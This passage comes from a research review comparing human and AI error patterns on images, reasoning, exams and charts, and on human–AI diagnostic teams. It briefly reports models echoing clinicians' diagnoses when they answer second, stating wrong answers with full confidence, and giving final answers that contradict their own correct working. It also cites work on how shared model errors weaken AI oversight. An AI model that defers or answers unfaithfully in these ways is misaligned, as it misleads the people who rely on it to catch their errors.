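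The result generalises poorly to Athreya and Malladi's other tasks. In one, people and models saw three objects and picked the odd one out. Opus 4.6 made the same choice as most people on 40% of trials, while always picking the same position would have given 39%. GPT-5.5 did best, with 56%. When the researchers repeated the test, people made the usual human choice about 86% of the time. The models' rankings on different tasks were only weakly to moderately correlated (0.15 to 0.62).

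Recent models also differ from people beyond still images. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) tested models on videos of physical events, and the correlation between what was difficult for models and for people was only 0.38. Of the items that at least one of two models got wrong, both got an average of 41% wrong, compared with 26% for a model and people. These percentages are not corrected for chance, so different error rates may explain part of the difference.

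The same study shows how a model can appear better than people because it does not share their mistakes. On the videos that fewer than half of the participants judged correctly, people were right 31% of the time and the model V-JEPA 2 was right 50% of the time, which is about what it would have scored by guessing. Something in these videos seems to have misled people without misleading the model in the same way. Some of the gap arises because the researchers chose these videos for people's low accuracy.

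### Errors on questions that people find easy

The most accurate models of late 2026 still fail on some simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 such questions, in 136 groups of four close variants. One asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers included a question only if at least one of several earlier models got it wrong. Four people then tried one question from each group, and the researchers kept the group only if at least three answered correctly.

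The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On the questions that people also tried, individual people were right 91% of the time without calculators or other tools. The best models are therefore at least as accurate as a typical person, even on questions chosen because models had failed them and most people had answered them correctly.

Nearly three-quarters of the 18 tested models' wrong answers (73%) were errors of visual perception, according to an AI judge. Miscounted objects and misjudged positions or directions were the most common. Kelly and colleagues also found that models do worst on different kinds of question from people:

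- People were most accurate on visual questions (84%) and least accurate on mathematics and step-by-step procedures (76%).
- Models were least accurate on visual questions (83%) and most accurate on mathematics and procedures (98%).

Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. The human figures include questions that the researchers later removed, so humans and models were not scored on the same set. But the five models used in writing the questions showed the same order of difficulty on the full set.

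Kelly and colleagues did not calculate κ, and it would be misleading on these questions. They removed most of the questions that people found hard, including many that people and models would both have got wrong, which biases the remaining set towards disagreement between people and models. Models were slightly less accurate on questions that all four people had answered correctly (89%) than on those that one person had missed (93%), but this pattern might not hold for a random sample of questions.

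The test is more informative about whether models share errors with each other. When at least three models failed within a group of four variants, the hardest variant accounted for 61% of the failures on average. If each model's failures had been distributed randomly among the variants, the figure would have been 43%. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, although the models came from three companies.

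Models also made some errors at random. When Kelly and colleagues asked each question six times, many models got some questions right on some tries and wrong on others. About half of the models' unreliability came from these questions, and the rest came from questions they always got wrong. Earlier comparisons could treat a network's answer to an image as fixed, but whether one of these models gets a question right on a single try depends partly on chance, as it does for people. Researchers therefore need to ask each question several times to learn which ones a model tends to get wrong.

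Longer reasoning does little to remove the visual errors. When one model, Gemini 4 Carbon, reasoned at length, it answered all four variants correctly on all four tries for 98% of the mathematical and procedural groups, compared with 55% when it reasoned briefly. For the visual groups, the figures were 70% and 67%. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) likewise found that about a third of the questions in its tests of vision-language models stayed wrong at every model size, but it did not compare the models' errors on these questions with people's.

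Some visual tasks remain much harder for models than for people. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), people solved 96% of problems such as counting tangled loops, while the best model tested in July, GPT-5.5, solved 11%. Companies have released stronger models since then. But *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) reports that models describing everyday scenes went from below the lowest-ranked people to close to the highest-ranked within a decade, though models and people sometimes relied on different parts of the image.

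### Training models to behave more like people

If larger models do not develop human-like errors on their own, researchers could train models to make them. Most attempts have instead trained models to match some other human measurement. Fel and colleagues' "neural harmonizer" (2022) trains a network to rely on the parts of an image that people consider important. Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) used people's judgements of which objects are similar to reshape how models represent images. Success at either goal is not evidence that a network gets the same images wrong as people do, because two observers can look at the same part of a blurred photograph and still disagree about what it shows.

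Gokce and colleagues alternated between training networks on brain recordings and on ordinary photographs. The networks became moderately better at predicting brain activity, usually including activity from other datasets. Training on more recordings improved them further. The researchers did not test whether the networks' errors changed. Qian and colleagues cite an earlier study by Dapello and colleagues in which training on recordings from monkeys made networks behave more like people. Training networks to resist adversarial changes has been less successful. In Reznik and colleagues' experiment, such networks still agreed with people less often than people agreed with one another.

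Models are rarely trained directly for a high κ. Wolff and colleagues came closest when they fitted a filter to the human answers on the model-vs-human benchmark. They worked out which images an observer should get right to agree best with the participants, then adjusted the filter so that OpenCLIP, itself unchanged, would classify those images correctly and the others incorrectly. For each image OpenCLIP was meant to get wrong, the filter favoured the wrong category to which the model already assigned the highest probability. The resulting κ was hardly higher than with simple blurring.

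A model trained this way could also reach a high κ without processing images as people do. It might learn that people do badly on low-contrast pictures and give wrong answers to them even when it could classify them correctly. To rule this out, researchers would have to test the model on new images and new kinds of distortion, and compare its errors with those of people whose answers they had not used in training. They could also check whether the model gives the same wrong answers as people.

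### Whether models should be expected to converge with people

One argument for convergence is that people and models have to make sense of the same world. In their "Platonic representation hypothesis", Huh and colleagues (2024) predict that models will represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve. If human vision is also a good solution to the same problem, models might come to resemble people too. The behavioural curve that Gokce and Schrimpf fitted and the shrinking difference between designs in their later work both support this idea.

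However, models can become more like each other without becoming more like people. Among the adversarially trained networks that Qian and colleagues tested, the average decision variable correlation was 0.69 between networks and 0.27 between networks and monkeys. Companies train their models on similar data with similar methods, which could make the models alike whether or not they have found the best way to represent the world. Even very similar representations would not guarantee the same errors, because errors tend to occur on close decisions, where small differences can change the answer.

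Wolff and colleagues argue the opposite, that a machine with superhuman accuracy must use features that people do not use and should therefore usually behave less like them. Part of this is arithmetic. If people are right on 72% of the images and a model on 95%, κ cannot exceed 0.24, even if the model uses exactly the same features as people. That limit is lower than the κ CLIP reached in 2021.

A model can also be more accurate than people without relying on different features. People make some mistakes because their attention lapses or they press the wrong button, and a model could avoid these. GPT-5.4 Pro recognised 85% of the silhouettes, compared with 72% for the average person, and its κ with people still reached the human–human level. The most accurate of the ten participants recognised 84%, however, so the model's accuracy was close to what a person can achieve.

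The argument is stronger when a model does much better than even the best people. On the checkerboard images in *LAION-C*, the best person was right 63% of the time and the best model 99%. The model could hardly gain that much just by having fewer lapses. Short exposure cannot explain the gap either, because people had 2.5 seconds to look at each image. The model probably extracts information that people do not, and training it to err like them would sacrifice much of that accuracy.

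## Comparing errors on language and reasoning questions

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so they could learn human mistakes along with human knowledge. To test this, researchers give people and models the same written questions and compare which ones each gets wrong. Comparing errors on text involves difficulties that hardly arise when a network sorts photographs into 16 categories.

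### What changes when the items are text

A network that classifies photographs always picks one of the permitted categories, but a language model may reply with a paragraph or a copy of the question. In *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models*, Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) asked eight models 851 questions about charts. Even after GPT-4 had extracted the relevant part of the answers, only 32–83% were in a usable form, depending on the model. Verma and colleagues tried both counting the rest as wrong, which penalises a model for ignoring the format, and leaving them out, which judges it only on the questions it managed to answer.

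Multiple-choice questions mostly avoid this problem, but the order of the options can affect a model's choice. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) therefore asked each question four times, so that every option appeared once in each position.

Because a language model's answers can vary between tries, Verma and colleagues asked each question ten times and recorded how often the answer was right. For multiple-choice questions, researchers can instead use the probability that the model assigns to each option, if the developer makes it available.

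Many exam questions and classic puzzles are online, so a model may have memorised the answers. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, wrote new puzzles patterned on old ones. Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, found that GPT-5 did no worse on Korean exam questions published after its training data ended, but only one year's exam was recent enough for this test.

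Human data for such questions often exist only as averages. The Korean exam board, for example, publishes the share of students who got each question wrong but no individual answers. These shares are enough to compute a model's κ with people, using the covariance formula from *More Accurate, Less Human*. If many people of similar ability answered each question, the shares also give the approximate κ between two of them:

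κ ≈ variance of the shares / (average share × (1 − average share))

If half the items are easy (90% right) and half are hard (10% right), this again gives 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64. The shares cannot show how much κ varies between pairs of people.

Researchers need only averages to correlate how hard each question is for people and for a model. But to learn whether people and models make the same mistake on a question, they have to compare which distractors (the wrong options in a multiple-choice question) each group chooses.

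### Errors that follow belief

People accept a bad argument more readily if they believe its conclusion. For example, "all flowers need water" and "roses need water" do not imply that roses are flowers, but the argument sounds fine because the conclusion is true. Arguments of this form, with two premises and a conclusion, are called syllogisms.

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether five language models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of PaLM 2, make such errors too. They gave 625 people one question from each of three logic tasks, then repeated the hardest task with another 360. On syllogisms, people and all five models were more accurate when a valid conclusion was believable or an invalid one was unbelievable.

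People and models could still have failed on different syllogisms, so Lampinen and colleagues also compared individual syllogisms of the same type. Those that more people got right were also easier for the models (p < 0.001), and the models tended to be less confident about syllogisms that took people longer. The p-value does not measure how strong the overlap was. The study also could not measure error consistency between people, because each person judged only one syllogism.

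The hardest task was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over the D and the 7, but people tend to choose the D and the 3, which the rule mentions. Both people and models generally did better with realistic rules, such as one about passengers showing passports. When they were wrong, the models chose the two cards mentioned in the rule less often than people did, and more often chose a card like the F, which is irrelevant to the rule. Part of this difference depended on how the researchers converted the models' probabilities into answers.

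Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible origins for the shared effect. Models may copy faulty inferences from human writing, or they may rely on belief for the same reason people do, which is that believable conclusions are usually true.

Some newer models almost never make these errors. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-20B judged more than 99% correctly, so the believability of a conclusion could have affected very few of their answers. κ between such a model and people who make these errors must be close to zero.

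Twelve of the 14 models did better on syllogisms where logic and belief agreed than on those where the two conflicted, by up to 47 percentage points. Poddar and colleagues interpret this gap as belief bias, but the mix of questions can produce it even if belief has no influence. By their counts, 64 of the 82 syllogisms on which logic and belief agree are invalid, but only 20 of the 78 on which they conflict are. A model that called every argument invalid would therefore score 78% when logic and belief agree and 26% when they conflict. Llama 3.2 3B, which had the 47-point gap, accepted only 16% of the valid arguments, and this tendency to answer "invalid" would by itself create a gap of about 43 points. The study had no human participants, so it cannot show whether the weaker models fail on the same syllogisms as people.

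### Everyday cause and effect

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) give the most detailed comparison of reasoning errors in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*. They gave 142 people and 46 models short scenarios with two possible completions. In one, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The correct answer is that the soup gets colder, but people and models often answered "warmer". When the soup was on the stove, nearly everyone answered correctly.

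People answered 71% of the questions correctly. The researchers divided the questions into 22 groups by topic and by whether the missing word was a cause or an outcome. Groups that were hard for people also tended to be hard for gemma-4-12b, a small open model (r = 0.89). This correlation is somewhat inflated, because gemma-4-12b fitted the human data best of all the models. Agreement on individual questions within a group was only moderate, although it remained after the researchers controlled for word frequency.

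Carelessness does not explain most of the human errors. Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group of 70 people and later repeated questions that participants had got wrong. Accuracy on the first and second presentations correlated at 0.60, and participants justified their wrong answers. This correlation measures how consistent people are with themselves, not how well different people agree.

More accurate models were not more human-like. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 90% of the questions and GPT-5.2 on 87%, but their answers predicted human accuracy less well than those of gemma-4-12b, which was right on only 61%.

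Studdiford and Lupyan also looked for the cause inside the models. Some artificial neurons responded mainly to the particular content of a scenario, such as a painting or a city, and others to its abstract structure. When the researchers disturbed the content-sensitive neurons, the models' answers lost more of their resemblance to people's. This is causal evidence about why the models err as they do, but the researchers can only infer from the similar errors that people also rely on matching familiar patterns.

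### Reading charts

Verma and colleagues used CHART-6, a collection of 851 chart questions from six tests, five of which were originally designed for people. For each test, they correlated the share of human answers to each question that were correct with the share of a model's ten tries that were correct. For the human reference, they compared two halves of the participants, as in decision-margin consistency.

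| Test | Questions | People | Closest model, usable answers only | GPT-4V, all answers | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGR (basic graph reading) | 13 | 1,135 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| VLAT (12 types of chart) | 53 | 1,135 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| CALVI (mostly misleading charts) | 60 | 497 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| HOLF (bar charts) | 384 | 531 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| HOLF-Multi (bars, lines, scatter plots) | 216 | 1,743 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
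| ChartQA-Human (charts from the web) | 125 | 50 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.89 |

Every model scored far below the human reference on every test. The reference is lowest on HOLF and ChartQA-Human, which have only about ten human answers per question. The model scores are uncertain on the shorter tests. On GGR, which has 13 questions, the 95% interval for GPT-4V runs from 0.02 to 0.45.

As with photographs, agreement was higher for broad categories than for single items. GPT-4V tended to do best on the same kinds of task as people, such as reading off a value (r = 0.94). But that correlation rests on only six data points, and the correlation across types of chart was 0.40 and not statistically significant.

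All eight models are now old. Verma and colleagues point out that Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 solve many complex chart problems, but it would take a new comparison to show whether their errors on charts resemble people's.

### Exams and document searches

Park and colleagues used 339 mathematics questions from Korea's national college entrance exam, which about half a million students take each year, so the error rate for each question is practically exact. Error rates were below 50% on 148 of the questions and above 75% on 78. If the error rates are spread evenly within each of the three difficulty bands that Park and colleagues report, κ between two typical students would be only about 0.3.

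Questions that more students missed were also harder for models. The human error rate explained 27% of the variation in the models' average accuracy when they had to answer almost immediately, and 18% when they could reason at length. These figures correspond to correlations of about 0.5 and 0.4. The models also wrote about 100 more tokens (pieces of text) for each additional percentage point of human error.

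Individual models differed more than these averages suggest. Park and colleagues scored each model by whether its remaining mistakes after long reasoning fell on questions that students found hard or easy. Some pairs of models had almost the same accuracy but nearly opposite scores. The strongest models make too few errors for such a comparison. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, answered 99.4% of the questions correctly, which leaves about two mistakes. The questions given to the models also differed slightly in format from the students' version, because the researchers removed the answer options that students could have used to guess.

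Säuberli and colleagues compared 18 open models with students on 549 reading, history and economics questions from US school tests and 504 reading questions from Cambridge English exams. They correlated the probability that a model gave to the correct option with the share of students who chose it. The correlations were highest on the easiest Cambridge questions, ranging from 0.32 to 0.56 across models. Most of the others were weaker, and larger models did not have consistently higher correlations.

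The human figure in this study was close to 1, but it comes from comparing the students' answers with a statistical model fitted to student answers, so it doesn't measure how well one group of students would predict another.

The models were even worse at predicting students' wrong answers. Säuberli and colleagues compared them with a baseline that gave all the distractors on a question the same probability. Only a few very large models beat the baseline, and only on the easiest Cambridge questions, even after the researchers adjusted every model's confidence to fit the student data. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025), however, reports moderate correlations between models' probabilities and the distractors that students chose. Small models matched students about as well as large ones did.

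*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) computes κ directly, on 500 questions that people and AI agents answered by searching collections of documents. κ between the human answers and each agent's was only 0.06–0.24, although overall accuracy was similar. But without a κ between different people, we cannot tell how much tired or inattentive participants lowered these values. Such lapses are probably more common in long searches than on short questions.

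### Errors that language models share

Convolutional networks agree with one another far more than with people, so researchers have asked whether language models also fail alike. κ is a poor fit for this question because it treats two different wrong answers as a match. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, replaced it with chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), which counts only identical answers as agreement and takes the models' confidence into account:

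1. For each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement.
2. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. Expected agreement is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × m, where m is the average of 1 / (number of options − 1). This assumes that unrelated models spread their errors evenly over the distractors.
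3. CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two fully confident models each answer 75 of 100 four-option questions correctly. Both are right on 70 and both are wrong on 20, so κ is 0.73. If they choose the same wrong option on 15 of those 20, observed agreement is 0.85, expected agreement is 0.58 and CAPA is 0.64. If they never choose the same wrong option, CAPA falls to 0.28, but κ is still 0.73.

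Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models had a higher CAPA with one another, and this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Question difficulty explained little of the trend.

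CAPA also rises when two models that favour the same options only become more confident, which could contribute to the trend. Goel and colleagues found similar trends with other measures, so confidence probably isn't the whole explanation. Klein and colleagues say their warnings about κ also apply to CAPA.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used a simpler measure in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*: how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. They took their data from two public leaderboards, which rank models on standard tests.

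| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

These figures come to about 0.34 and 0.40 when corrected for chance in the same way as misclassification agreement. Models agreed more if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture.

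Random choice is a weak baseline because question writers try to make some wrong options tempting. Mistakes in the answer key can also create agreement, as wrong labels do for photographs. This especially affects accurate models, because they make fewer real errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identified 160 questions, out of about 12,000, that all 37 tested models got wrong. On some of these, all 37 gave the same answer, as one would expect if the key were wrong.

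Shared errors also appear in newer tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) compared 12 models on common-sense questions with a hidden catch and found more mixed results. The pairs that most often failed together were weaker open models, and Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five of the least similar pairs. But the study doesn't correct for accuracy when it reports how often both models fail, so a model that rarely fails will seem unlike all the others.

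### Whether models share their errors with people

The leaderboard and legal studies include no answers from people who took the same tests, so they show only that models resemble one another. Kim and colleagues' third dataset includes human judgements. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers treated their own ratings as correct. The differences between the models' ratings and the human ones correlated at about 0.65 between typical models from different companies. This correlation does not by itself establish that models depart from people in the same way, because part of it arises from subtracting the same human rating from both models' ratings. For example, if the researchers rated one applicant too generously, every model would appear too harsh.

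Two models may choose the same distractor because it also tempts people, or because the models learned from the same texts. Student answers can help to distinguish these explanations. The US school tests that Säuberli and colleagues used come with the share of students who chose each option, so researchers could check whether students also prefer the distractors that models share. Säuberli and colleagues found a poor match between model and student answers, which suggests that students often prefer other distractors, at least when compared with open models of up to 72 billion parameters.

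Accuracy also seems to relate differently to models' similarity to one another and their similarity to people. Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, while the most accurate models in Studdiford and Lupyan's study were less like people than a small, error-prone one. The two studies used different models and questions, so they do not establish that the same models are becoming more like one another and less like people.

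## What shared errors mean when people and models work together

A doctor and a model can catch each other's mistakes only if they misdiagnose different patients. Even then, the doctor has to watch for errors she would not make herself.

### How often both are wrong

In the 200-image example, the person is wrong on 20% of the images and the model on 30%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the images. In fact, both are wrong on 12.5%. The link to error consistency is:

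share both get wrong = (error rate 1 × error rate 2) + κ × (1 − expected agreement) / 2

In this example, the person and the model are both wrong on a share of 0.06 + 0.34 × 0.38 / 2 = 0.125 of the images. The model is right on 15 of the 40 images that the person gets wrong. With independent errors it would have been right on 28, so a model that tends to make the same errors as the person is a weaker second opinion.

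The person, the model, or both are right on 87.5% of the images. To reach that accuracy as a team, they must pick the right answer on all 50 images where only one of them is right. The person is right on 35 of these, so she must choose correctly on more than 35 to do better than she would alone.

Overlapping errors also make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. With only two possible answers, the person and the model would agree on 150 images and be wrong on 25 of them, or 17%. Someone who assumed their errors were independent would expect about 10%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, a working paper on when AI advice helps, calls this mistake "correlation neglect". With more possible answers, two observers who are both wrong may disagree, which warns them that at least one of them is wrong.

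κ can be low even when a person and a model share a worrying number of errors. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals measure this overlap on their own cases before adopting a language model. In their invented example, a clinician is wrong on 9.5% of 1,000 cases, a model on 7.5%, and both on 1.5%. That is 2.1 times the 0.71% expected from independent errors, yet κ is only 0.10. Reporting the share of cases that both get wrong, as well as κ, is therefore important when both observers are accurate.

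Such an audit needs many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if joint errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent. At the error rates in their example, a pair with independent errors would pass this test in 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

### When a mixed pair does better

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a person and a network make a better pair than two people or two networks. The 145 participants sorted noisy photographs into 16 categories and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five convolutional networks classified the same 4,800 images. A statistical method then combined each pair's answers, so nobody saw anyone else's.

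Mixed pairs usually did best. The correlation between the underlying scores was about 0.4 for a person and a network, 0.7 for two people and 0.65–0.75 for two networks. (This is not κ, since it also reflects how confident each observer was.) The accuracy of a pair rises with

√((s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂) / (1 − ρ²))

where s₁ and s₂ measure how clearly each member distinguishes the correct category from the others, and ρ is the correlation between them. With correlations close to the measured ones, a mixed pair beats both alternatives only if the network's s is between about 0.8 and 1.4 times the person's. If the person's and the network's scores were uncorrelated, the range would widen to about 0.5–2.4. A model can therefore be less accurate than people and still help them more than another person would, but it can't be much less accurate. AlexNet, the weakest of the five networks, was sometimes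 a worse partner than a second person.

Confidence helped settle disagreements. On the noisiest images, mixed pairs were right 74.8% of the time when the method used both members' confidence and corrected for their typical confusions, compared with 63.6% when it did neither.

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) found a similar benefit in medicine. The study combined 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses that physicians gave for 2,133 written cases with lists from five language models, including GPT-4. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians improved the group's accuracy more than adding another physician.

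The errors still overlapped considerably. Physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases, but in only 30–38% of the cases that a given model missed. The published percentages imply that κ between a physician and a model was about 0.3. A model can thus be a useful partner even if its errors are far from independent of a person's.

Evidence from breast screening is mixed on whether AI and human readers make the same errors. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers on which an AI system and human readers had disagreed. The cancers that the AI missed had a median size of 9 millimetres, compared with 21 millimetres for those that people missed, so the two seem to have different weaknesses. But a study of disagreements cannot show how often both miss the same cancer. Amoei and colleagues also cite other work in which lesions that were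 hard for radiologists were hard for AI.

The requirement for a guaranteed benefit is stricter. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that a decision maker who is unsure how good each source is can guarantee an improvement if the person's and the AI's errors are negatively correlated. However, κ is positive in most comparisons of people and models.

### Whether people can use the help

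A statistical method can weigh two answers consistently, but in practice a person usually decides whether to follow the model. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) reanalysed seven medical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. Only three of the seven studies had final decisions that were more accurate than both the clinicians' first answers and the AI's.

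The published counts let us compare the overlap of errors with the result. The table shows two of the studies.

| | Knee scans, simulated AI | Colorectal endoscopy, real AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 76% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 73% |
| Both wrong | 5% | 13% |
| κ between clinicians and AI | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| At least one right | 95% | 87% |
| Clinicians after seeing the AI's answer | 77% | 80% |

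On the knee scans, the AI's errors were almost independent of the clinicians', so the AI could have corrected most of the clinicians' mistakes. But the clinicians hardly improved and ended up less accurate than the AI alone. In the endoscopy study, the errors overlapped much more, yet the clinicians gained about three points and did better than the AI. The studies differ in many other ways, but they show that low overlap gives clinicians a chance to improve without ensuring that they will.

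In all four studies without a joint benefit, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, who seem to have trusted themselves too much. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer only 16–41% of the time, compared with 77% for the endoscopists. Campagner and colleagues describe these four studies as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but the clinicians kept their answer 85–91% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong.

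People can also defer too readily to models. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which incorrect advice from a language model lowered physicians' accuracy by 14–18 percentage points, even though the physicians had 20 hours of training in using AI. Models can defer to people as well. In another trial, when the model answered after the clinician, its answer contained all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of 58 sampled cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. A κ measured while people and models work separately may therefore be much lower than their overlap once they see each other's answers.

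To preserve independence, Amoei and colleagues want clinicians to record their judgement before they see the model's, and want a second clinician to settle disagreements. But committing to an answer first may be one reason so many clinicians stuck to theirs in the seven studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, all of which used this order.

Even clinicians who use a model's advice well gain little from it on cases that both they and the model get wrong. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* compared physicians with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 40 cases. At first, the model solved 13 cases that most physicians got wrong, and everyone got another 4 wrong. After the physicians saw the model's answers, the number of cases that the model solved but most physicians got wrong fell from 13 to 4, while the number that everyone got wrong fell only from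 4 to 3.

### Images that defeat both networks and dermatologists

Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, looked for such shared failures in close-up images of skin lesions. They trained five convolutional networks to distinguish eight conditions and tested each only on images it had not trained on. All five failed on the same 823 images. If their errors had been unrelated, all five would have failed on no more than about three.

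Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then diagnosed 190 images that the networks had misclassified and 80 that all five had classified correctly. Cino and colleagues tried to include at least ten images of each condition in both groups, but some conditions had too few misclassified images. They analysed the images on which the dermatologists reached a majority diagnosis.

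| | Networks all wrong | Networks all right |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a majority diagnosis | 152 | 74 |
| Majority matched the reference diagnosis | 29.6% | 66.2% |
| κ between majority and reference diagnosis | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Agreement among dermatologists (Fleiss' κ) | 0.275 | 0.456 |

These κ values measure agreement with the reference diagnosis, not error consistency. The 0.08 means that the dermatologists' diagnoses of the difficult images matched the reference hardly more often than expected by chance. Calling every lesion a melanoma would have been right on 38% of those images.

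The difficult group contained a larger share of melanomas, but this does not explain the gap. If the dermatologists had diagnosed each condition as well as they did in the control group, they would have been right on about 70% of the difficult images. Some of the same images are therefore hard for both the dermatologists and the networks.

Cino and colleagues' study doesn't show how much dermatologists' and networks' errors overlap in ordinary practice. It compared images that all the networks got wrong with images that all got right, and leaving out everything in between exaggerates the contrast. Even in this selected set, each side could have corrected some of the other's errors, since the dermatologists correctly diagnosed 45 images that every network got wrong and misdiagnosed 25 that every network got right.

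The abstract calls poor image quality a "primary driver" of the shared failures, but the conclusion says only that it partially explained them. The evidence fits the weaker claim. Dermatologists flagged 18 of the 270 images as blurred or otherwise poor. Even if all 18 were among the 152 difficult images and all were misdiagnosed, removing them would raise accuracy only from 30% to 34%. One caption also says such images were excluded from the analysis, in which case they could not have lowered accuracy. Milder defects, such as hair across the lesion, may have contributed.

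Wrong labels are another possible cause. Cino and colleagues could trace the source of the label for 254 of the 823 difficult images, and microscopic examination of tissue had confirmed 245 of these. For the rest, they had to rely on the datasets' general descriptions of their labels. The dermatologists' disagreements are also evidence against wrong labels as the main cause. If the images were clear and only the labels were wrong, the dermatologists should have agreed with one another on a different diagnosis, but they agreed less than on the controls.

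The images may lack the information needed for a diagnosis. If so, we can learn little from the shared errors about whether networks and dermatologists use similar strategies, and a biopsy would help more than another reader, human or machine.

### Foreseeing where a model will fail

A supervisor who can't check everything has to guess where a model is likely to be wrong. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that this is harder with AI than with people. Human errors tend to cluster at the edges of someone's knowledge, increase with fatigue and come with signs of uncertainty. Institutions have built checks around these patterns, such as rotating casino dealers and counting surgical instruments. Schneier and Sanders say language models' errors are scattered across topics and stated with full confidence, so the usual checks may miss them.

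They also point to similarities, such as the effect of question wording on both models and people in opinion polls. Some unfamiliar errors allow new checks, such as asking a model the same question many times, which would annoy a person.

Their description only partly fits recent models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, most wrong answers were visual perception errors, so the failures were not scattered evenly. Kelly and colleagues also found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their failures, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Other errors remain strange. In 42 of 132 failures on simple text procedures, mostly by small models, the model worked out the correct result and then gave a different final answer.

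People often expect an AI to fail on the tasks that humans find hard. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people therefore infer too much from an AI's failure on a task that is easy for humans, or its success on a hard one. κ indicates how well human difficulty predicts a model's errors. If κ were zero, the model would fail equally often on the images a person gets wrong and the ones she gets right. In the 200-image example, it fails on 63% of the images she gets wrong and 22% of those she gets right, so her own difficulties are a useful but unreliable guide.

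Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from a model's answers. They showed participants how a model had answered one question and asked whether this changed their expectations of its answer to another. They collected 18,972 judgements across 79 tasks, then trained a small language model to predict people's expectations and compared its predictions with the answers of eight models.

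If users relied on a model whenever they thought it was more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 matched their expectations best of the eight models, scoring 0.569. If they required 99% confidence, it matched them worst, scoring 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences. But all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 at that threshold, on a sample of 500 question pairs, so the evidence that GPT-4 falls from best to worst is weak.

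Teaching people about a model's errors may help them decide when to use it. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) gave 20 people descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses, and 18 of them became better at judging when to use it. Practice may explain some of the gain, because participants saw the same questions before and after the lesson and there was no untaught group. They also got worse on some subjects, including moral scenarios, where their accuracy fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because they applied descriptions that did not fit. An earlier study with the same teaching material found no improvement in the joint accuracy of people and the model.

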